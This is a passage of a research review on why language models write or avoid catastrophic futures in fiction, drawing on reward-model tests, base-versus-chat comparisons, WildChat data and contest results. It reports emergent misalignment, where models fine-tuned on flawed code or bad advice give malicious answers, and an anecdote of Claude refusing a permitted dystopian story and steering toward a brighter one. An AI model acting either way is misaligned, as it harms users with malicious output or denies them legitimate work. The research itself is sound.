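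A small signal does seem to have become a strong default in the case of lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write or tell a story, with no further details, and collected 20,000 stories. Just 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", were so common that 88.3 per cent of the stories contained at least one. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent. (Dorothy's profession, librarian, is also among the 11.)

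They then searched OLMo 3's public training data. The words were rare in the general text, and only 3.8 per cent of the stories in the post-training data contained any of them. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0 per cent in the example answers to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

This fits the idea that preference training amplifies small differences, but Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the answer that raters accepted from each pair. If the rejected answers had just as many lighthouses, the raters' choices wouldn't have trained the model to favor them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards the "safest" stories, since much of the other fiction in the data involves copyrighted characters or adult content. If they are right, stories about mass death might become rarer for the same reason. Their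 word counts can't test this, and their prompts didn't mention the future.

### What reward models score highly

*StoryAlign* offers the most direct evidence about how reward models score fiction. Its test has 1,133 items, each with a premise, one story that counts as the best and three that count as worse. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the best story highest, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

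For most items, four language models wrote the stories and four others ranked them. People checked the rankings and supplied their own rankings when the models strongly disagreed. About 250 premises also came with a story by a human writer. In the part of the test that compares human stories with model stories, the human story is always the right answer.

| Scorer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
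| Eight existing reward models | 15% to 50% |
| GPT-4o as a judge, the best existing scorer | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training on story preferences | 24% and 61% |
| Qwen3 8B, before and after training on story preferences | 54% and 75% |

Four of the eight reward models scored below chance. The lowest was right only 15 per cent of the time, so it must have tended fairly consistently to rank one of the worse stories first. GPT-4o's lead may be partly due to how the test was built, because most of the right answers began as votes by other large models.

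Existing reward models are less accurate on human stories, which *StoryAlign* interprets as a tendency to favour text written by language models. This tendency could, on average, reward happy endings even if the reward models have no direct preference for them, because human stories seem to end badly more often than models' stories do. Nobody has tested whether it does.

The researchers trained the two small models in the table on about 100,000 pairs of stories:

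- About 6,000 pairs consist of two human stories, with the more widely read one as the winner.
- In about 30,000, a human story beats a model's rewrite of it.
- In about 10,000, a model that had seen the human continuation beats one that hadn't.
- In the rest, which make up roughly half, one model wrote both stories and another picked the winner.

Training improved accuracy a good deal, including on the human stories. The trained reward models were also better at choosing among 16 stories that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for the same premise. In less than 30 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, they picked the story that people had ranked lower. But the study only used the new reward models to select from finished stories. It didn't use them to train a model to write stories, so it can't show how that would affect the model's endings.

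The study doesn't isolate endings or tone either. Its five criteria are coherence, creativity, characterization, fluency and relevance, and a story can do well on all of them whether or not it ends in catastrophe. Some of the rewritten stories in the training data differ from the originals only in their endings, but those rewrites were meant to damage the plot. These pairs could still be useful, because if the models' replacement endings are usually happier than the human ones, training a reward model on the pairs would teach it to score happy endings lower.

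Researchers could test for a preference directly at little expense. They could write two endings for each of a few hundred stories, one in which the catastrophe stops and one in which it doesn't, and have readers confirm that the two are equally well written. They could then score both endings with existing reward models. The same test would work for language models that grade stories under instructions to ignore the subject matter. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 grades short stories using instructions which state that it has no preferences about ideas or themes. Such instructions may reduce a bias towards hopeful stories without removing it.

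### Base and chat models on the same openings

If a base model and its chat version continue the same opening, any difference between the continuations must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted the models. The best comparison of this kind is still Li and colleagues' study of OLMo 32B. None of its three story collections is about the future, and the researchers didn't code catastrophes or endings, but the full results for emotion complicate the idea that post-training makes fiction more cheerful. The table shows the share of sentences with each main emotion in continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*.

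| Emotion | Human writers | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8% | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Sadness and loss | 9% | 2% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| Warmth | 6% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

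Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust) fell mostly before preference training, when the model learned from example answers. Preference training had its largest effect on surprise and curiosity, which it roughly halved. Fear and sadness ended up slightly above the human level and far above the base model's, while warmth stayed slightly below the human level. The fully trained model's stories were calmer than people's but not noticeably happier.

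The high level of conflict in the base model's stories also seems to depend on the material. When it continued stories from a writing workshop or a free publishing site, it wrote about as much conflict as the human authors. The fully trained model wrote about half as much.

Only the later versions had received an instruction, so Li and colleagues also tested the base model with the same instruction as plain text. For the *New Yorker* stories, this lowered the combined share of conflict and surprise from 79 per cent to 69. The share was 37 per cent after training on example answers, so the instruction alone accounts for about a quarter of the drop from 79 to 37. It made almost no difference for the other two collections.

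They also compared base and chat versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The chat version had a lower combined share of conflict and surprise in all three families and for all three collections, so the pattern isn't limited to OLMo.

Post-training also reduced variety in style. Each version of OLMo continued every opening five times. After training on example answers, this variation among the five continuations was 83 per cent of the base model's. It fell to 37 per cent after preference training, then rose slightly to 43 per cent after the final stage. The formula predicts this kind of narrowing, but these figures don't measure whether the plots became more alike.

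*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that when a base model and a chat model from the Llama 3 8B family wrote stories together, the stories varied more in their turning points and emotional intensity than those the chat model wrote alone, and were of comparable quality. The base model apparently still had some of the variety that the chat model had lost. If the same is true of endings, a grim ending that a chat model almost never writes may still be common in its base model's stories.

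Endings in a study like this would be hard to code because the chat versions were instructed to bring the story to its conclusion, but in the main experiment the base model was not. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also averaged 12 sentences, compared with 43 for the fully trained model. Many of its stories may stop before reaching an ending, which would inflate its unresolved rate. A fair comparison would give the base model and the chat versions the same instruction and leave out stories that break off.

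### Refusals and softened villains

A chat model can also keep a catastrophe out of a story by declining to write it. On timboucher.ca, a writer of dystopian fiction describes asking Claude to continue a story about wearable devices that harvest energy from stress. Claude suggested a different story that "brings more light into the world". The writer presumes that this was Claude 2.1, a model from late 2023, so the anecdote is several generations out of date. It is also a single case, and Claude was inconsistent, since it had already written perhaps 70 per cent of the story when the writer went back to revise it.

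Refusals to write catastrophes can lower the measured catastrophe rate. Suppose a model would write a catastrophe in 40 of 200 stories but declines half of those 40. A researcher who discards the refusals finds 20 catastrophes in 180 stories, a rate of 11 per cent instead of 20 per cent. Refusals therefore need their own category.

Softening is harder to detect, because the model still writes a complete story, but with a milder villain than the user wanted. The closest measurement is the role-play result mentioned earlier, which *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) credits to Yi and colleagues. They found that models played characters steadily less faithfully as the characters became more villainous. If models also soften villains in the stories they write, the catastrophe rate could fall, because a tyrant who keeps agreeing to negotiate will probably kill fewer people. But narrating a villain's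 actions may be easier for a model than speaking as the villain.

The effect of safety training may be hard to separate from that of general text because, as *The Storyteller in the Model* argues, safety training also draws on human text in which most characters are helpful. But OLMo 3 shows that a model's default stories can be much tamer than its training data. Hamilton and Mimno found much adult content and crude humour in the stories in its post-training data, yet the model doesn't typically write either. Mass death may not follow the same pattern, because fear and sadness became more common in OLMo's fiction after post-training.

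### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can also make the model's output much darker. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

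Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

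Reinforcement learning with a bad enough reward can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader gave only scores, with no examples of malicious text, and the model still became misaligned in several of the subjects they tried. Ordinary ratings are very different from this grader, but the result makes it more plausible that rewarding one quality of a story could affect others.

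*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes later work by other researchers who found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The affected models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, but their misalignment shows in their answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society.

The explanation may involve fiction. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after the bad training. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found patterns with similar effects in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for text associated with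 them. They repeatedly found narratives about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Those villains don't have to be AIs. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on three harmful datasets, and every model became misaligned each time, including the one that had seen almost no text about AI. The models may fall back on mostly human characters, or the effect may not depend on story characters at all. Finding villains in the associated text doesn't show that the text caused the behaviour.

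The evidence on misaligned models so far concerns their answers to questions, so it does not show whether they write more stories in which an AI enslaves humanity, though that would be natural to expect. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, and none of their categories is creative writing. The closest prompts are questions about power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model that gives a hostile answer to such a question presents the plan as its own, whereas a hostile AI in a story may be only a character.

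Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies a good deal from one question to another, so results for questions about power may not carry over to fiction. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on bad car advice and another on good car advice, then have both continue the same neutral story openings. The good advice is a control, because any fine-tuning on short, practical answers might change how a model tells stories.

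Emergent misalignment is an unlikely reason for an ordinary chatbot to write about a plague, since developers don't knowingly train their products on sabotaged code. It is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed it completely from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples.

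## Evidence from real use

Outside the laboratory, people mostly type a request and read what comes back. Some have sent the results to magazines, and others have let researchers publish their conversations.

### The three scientists

In late 2022 Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, began receiving submissions that seemed slightly off. He described a typical one in Intelligencer's *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*. It is the year "2250-something", the Earth's environment is collapsing, and only three scientists can save everyone. Each scientist gets a paragraph of description, then they have solved the problem and the story ends with a celebration like the one in *Star Wars*. Clarke had received "dozens of this story", and he concluded that they came from ChatGPT. Some senders had left in the prompt, which was often as simple as "Write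 a 1,000-word science-fiction story."

This example is the closest evidence from real use to the pattern of an invention resolving a catastrophe. The prompt names a genre but no threat, so the model added the collapsing environment. The example also suggests that the genre label matters, since prompts that named only a nationality mostly produced stories about small towns and festivals.

Clarke's account isn't enough to calculate a catastrophe rate, though. According to the Chicago Review of Books (2024), *Clarkesworld* received more than 500 machine-generated stories in February 2023, on top of its usual 1,100 or so submissions a month. But nobody knows over what period Clarke's "dozens" of stories about the three scientists arrived, so their share of the machine-generated stories is unknown. He also remembers this plot because it kept coming back, and editors recognise machine-written stories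 partly by their familiar plots. Those with less familiar plots might have passed as human work.

The remedy is uncertain too. Three scientists suggest an invention, but Clarke complained that the stories skip the part where the problem gets solved.

Sheila Williams, the editor of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, had a similar experience. She received more than 20 stories called "The Last Hope", each under a different name and from a different email address, according to Mezha.Media, which was relaying a report in The Verge. The title suggests a catastrophe, but a coder would need to know the plot to classify the stories. In *ChatGPT and Me*, Williams (2024) estimated that by early 2024 she had seen "hundreds, possibly thousands" of ChatGPT submissions. She thought the senders had found the magazine through online advice on making money. Such senders have little reason to revise, so their submissions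 may be closer to the model's first answer than stories from users who care about the result.

### What people ask for

Published conversations are more informative because they include the prompts. The Allen Institute for AI built one collection, WildChat, by offering two free chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, to people who agreed to let it publish their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed the 573,453 English-language conversations in WildChat's first release.

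The researchers first searched the prompts for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", but "script" can also mean computer code, and many requests for fiction use none of these words. So they removed conversations that were probably not fiction, using a list of terms such as "python" and "cover letter", and had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the rest from their first three exchanges. They checked its labels on 300 conversations that all three researchers had read. In this sample, 97 per cent of the conversations it labelled fiction were fiction, and it identified 94 per cent of the fiction.

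By this count, 34 per cent of the conversations asked for fiction. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the figure to 7.1 per cent, because 2 per cent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. About half of the fiction was fanfiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing works, and 27 per cent was sexually explicit.

Gupta and colleagues did not count science fiction or catastrophes. The common requests they mention are romance, time travel, vampires and happy endings. The most prolific user started nearly the same scene thousands of times, with characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. In the scene, a woman unexpectedly goes into labour and her friends look for a phone. In the version the researchers quote, the model adds a phone, paramedics and a healthy baby. The emergency endangers nobody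 outside the room.

Another user wrote more than 30 similar prompts about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. When this user asked for more, they supplied the plot, in which Meredith and her fellow traveller have a son named Peyton. An experimenter who types only "continue" leaves far more of the story to the model, and some readers do the same. One fanfiction writer complained on Reddit that a devoted reader was putting each new chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one without waiting two weeks for the writer's own.

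The median opening prompt for fiction was 103 words long, and the average reply was 385. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should test models on similarly detailed prompts instead of short, generic ones. This is good advice for studying what people actually read, though short prompts are still better for measuring a model's defaults.

### Why transcripts don't show a default

Even a complete count of the catastrophes in WildChat would mostly reflect its users. They choose the genre, supply much of the plot, revise it, and start again when they dislike the result.

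The effect of re-rolling depends on which stories a researcher counts. Suppose a model writes a catastrophe in 20 per cent of its answers to a prompt. One group of users re-rolls until they get a story without a catastrophe, and a second group re-rolls until they get a story with one.

| Stories counted | Users who want no catastrophe | Users who want one |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, pooled | 20% | 20% |
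| Average of each user's own rate | 11% | 40% |
| Only the last attempt | 0% | 100% |

Pooling every attempt gives the right answer here because each attempt is a new draw from the same prompt. Real users may change the prompt between attempts. The *Doki Doki* user would repeat a prompt for a while and then extend it, typically with part of a reply. If someone did that with a story about a plague, the plague would be in the prompt for every later attempt.

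Pooling also gives heavy users a lot of weight. *Doki Doki Literature Club!* appears in 11.5 per cent of all the fiction conversations but ranks much lower when each user is counted only once. Similarly, one user who requested many stories about drowned cities could have raised the catastrophe rate of the whole collection.

The last row of the table matters for stories that people post online, because users share only what they chose to keep, which may be quite unlike what the model usually writes.

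A researcher could still use WildChat to estimate roughly what models write by default. The fiction labels are public, so the researcher could select short requests for a story about the future that mention no threat, keep one per user, and code only the model's first reply. Around 4,400 users asked for fiction at least twice, so there should be some suitable prompts, though perhaps not many. The results would describe models from 2023 and 2024 and users who were probably more technically minded than most.

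### What catastrophic futures do to readers

Experiments on climate communication give some idea of how such stories affect audiences, although people, not language models, made nearly all the texts and images used. In 2020 Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues had Americans read short stories about climate change. The stories had small positive effects on readers' beliefs and attitudes about global warming immediately afterwards, but these were no longer statistically detectable a month later.

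In 2020, Brandi Morris and colleagues varied whether a climate appeal ended optimistically or pessimistically. Pessimistic endings increased people's sense of risk and their belief that action could make a difference. The researchers attribute this to stronger emotional arousal.

In an earlier study, Saffron O'Neill and colleagues (2013) asked people in Australia, Britain and the United States to sort newspaper images. Pictures of climate impacts made the issue feel important but made people feel less able to do anything about it, while pictures of future energy technology made them feel more able. This result is less encouraging about perceived control, but the two results don't flatly contradict each other, since a photograph of a flood has no argument or ending. Together, they are a good reason to distrust the simple claim that doom paralyses people.

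People's willingness to act depends on how much effort the action takes. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported testing 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the effects of climate change increased people's willingness to share information more than any other intervention. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

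Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with futures written by a language model, or with model-written stories about pandemics, wars or hostile AI. A first experiment could use the four stories about Dorothy's morning. Each reader would get one: the chairs, the fever that empties the town, the fever with the filter, or the war with the treaty. Readers would then report their worry and sense of control, and choose whether to give some of their payment to a relevant charity. Those who read about the filter might feel reassured and give less than those who read about the treaty, because the laboratory in Leeds needed no help from the public. Telling half of the readers that a model wrote the story would show whether authorship matters. Because these readers would be assigned their stories, the experiment wouldn't show how the plague story affects someone who chose to ask for it and regenerated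 it eleven times.

### How stories get back into training data

A story written by one model can also become training text for the next. This would change how often models write catastrophes only if someone puts the stories where developers will collect them, the developers' filters keep them, and there are enough of them.

The first step certainly happens. Rettberg and Wigers describe Amazon as flooded with AI-generated books and cite Tuuli Hongisto's study of titles that list ChatGPT as an author. Researchers also add to the supply. Rettberg and Wigers put their own collection online, and WildChat is a large public collection of model-written text. The stories about scientists that Clarke received probably went no further than his inbox, unless their senders submitted them elsewhere.

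Tice and colleagues and Anthropic have also shown directly that developers can train on such text, by doing so deliberately. We can only guess how much model-written fiction has entered commercial training data by accident, and what effect it has on later stories.

A loop like this can settle at a stable rate. Suppose that 30 per cent of human stories about the future contain a catastrophe, and that each model writes catastrophes at half the rate in its training text. The first model's rate is 15 per cent. If the previous model wrote a tenth of the stories in each new training set, the rate would settle at about 14 per cent. If it wrote half of them, the rate would settle at 10 per cent. The rate would fall to zero only if human stories disappeared from the training data. A model that wrote catastrophes more often than its training text did would raise the rate instead.

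### Attempts to change the supply

Some people want to influence models deliberately by changing the fiction in their training data. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook asked for money to generate novels about friendly AIs for future models to train on. He guessed that a typical training set includes about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70 per cent of it.

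His project, Hyperstition AI, has since released 5,000 novels. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he says that they retell out-of-copyright plots with a supportive AI companion added, and that some people at AI laboratories were already experimenting with them. If his guesses are right and a developer uses every book, the novels, at 100,000 words each, would cut the misbehaving share from 70 per cent to about 47 per cent. The rewritten classics that Tice and colleagues trained on appear to come from the same project.

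A second collection has 40,000 short stories about angel-like beings who are unfailingly good to people. Each story had to illustrate some of the principles in Anthropic's constitution, and one of these was to minimise existential risk. *Special Persona Training*, the project's report, notes that the team only sometimes managed to avoid the obvious villain for stories about that principle, "Doctor Apocalypse". Anyone who wants stories about hopeful futures is likely to meet the same difficulty, because a story about preventing a catastrophe has to include the threat of one.

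Hyperstition's 2026 Unslop contest had a different purpose. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst quotes its call for entries, which begins "Right now AI fiction sucks" and asks for systems that write better stories. Entries had to be under 10,000 words, with no human editing of the model's output, and the organisers offered to pay for the finalists' Claude subscriptions. The quoted call doesn't mention hopeful futures or training data, so a well-written story about a plague that kills everyone would have met the rules.

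The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* describes the results, on first impression, as "not slop, but it's also not especially good". Gwern, who has written at length about the entries, claims that many of them are hidden allegories about chatbots, often with the moral that AIs deserve more freedom. One of his examples is "The Tallyman", about a supernatural debt collector who can't break his own rules.

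Readers disagreed about "The Tallyman" in the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, which the user networked started. One found no allegory in the story, and another agreed that the collector stands for an AI but couldn't find the moral. Anyone counting rogue AI plots should leave such stories out, because almost any monster that obeys rules can be read as a machine. To test Gwern's claim, someone could mix the entries with human stories, hide who wrote them and ask readers which ones are about AI.

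The contest can't show what models write by default, because the entrants designed elaborate prompts and the organisers eliminated more than a hundred applicants before anyone submitted a story. There is also no evidence yet that the contest has changed the fiction people read or the text developers train on.

A smaller contest does aim to produce training data. *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, an announcement by the groups CaML and Sentient Futures, offers $5,000 in prizes for model-written stories and essays in which AI protects animals or digital minds. The organisers plan to offer the collection to AI companies. They score each piece by how strongly it activates a pattern associated with compassion inside a small Llama model, so a story set in a catastrophe could still score very well, such as one in which a kind AI rescues the last whales from a dead ocean.
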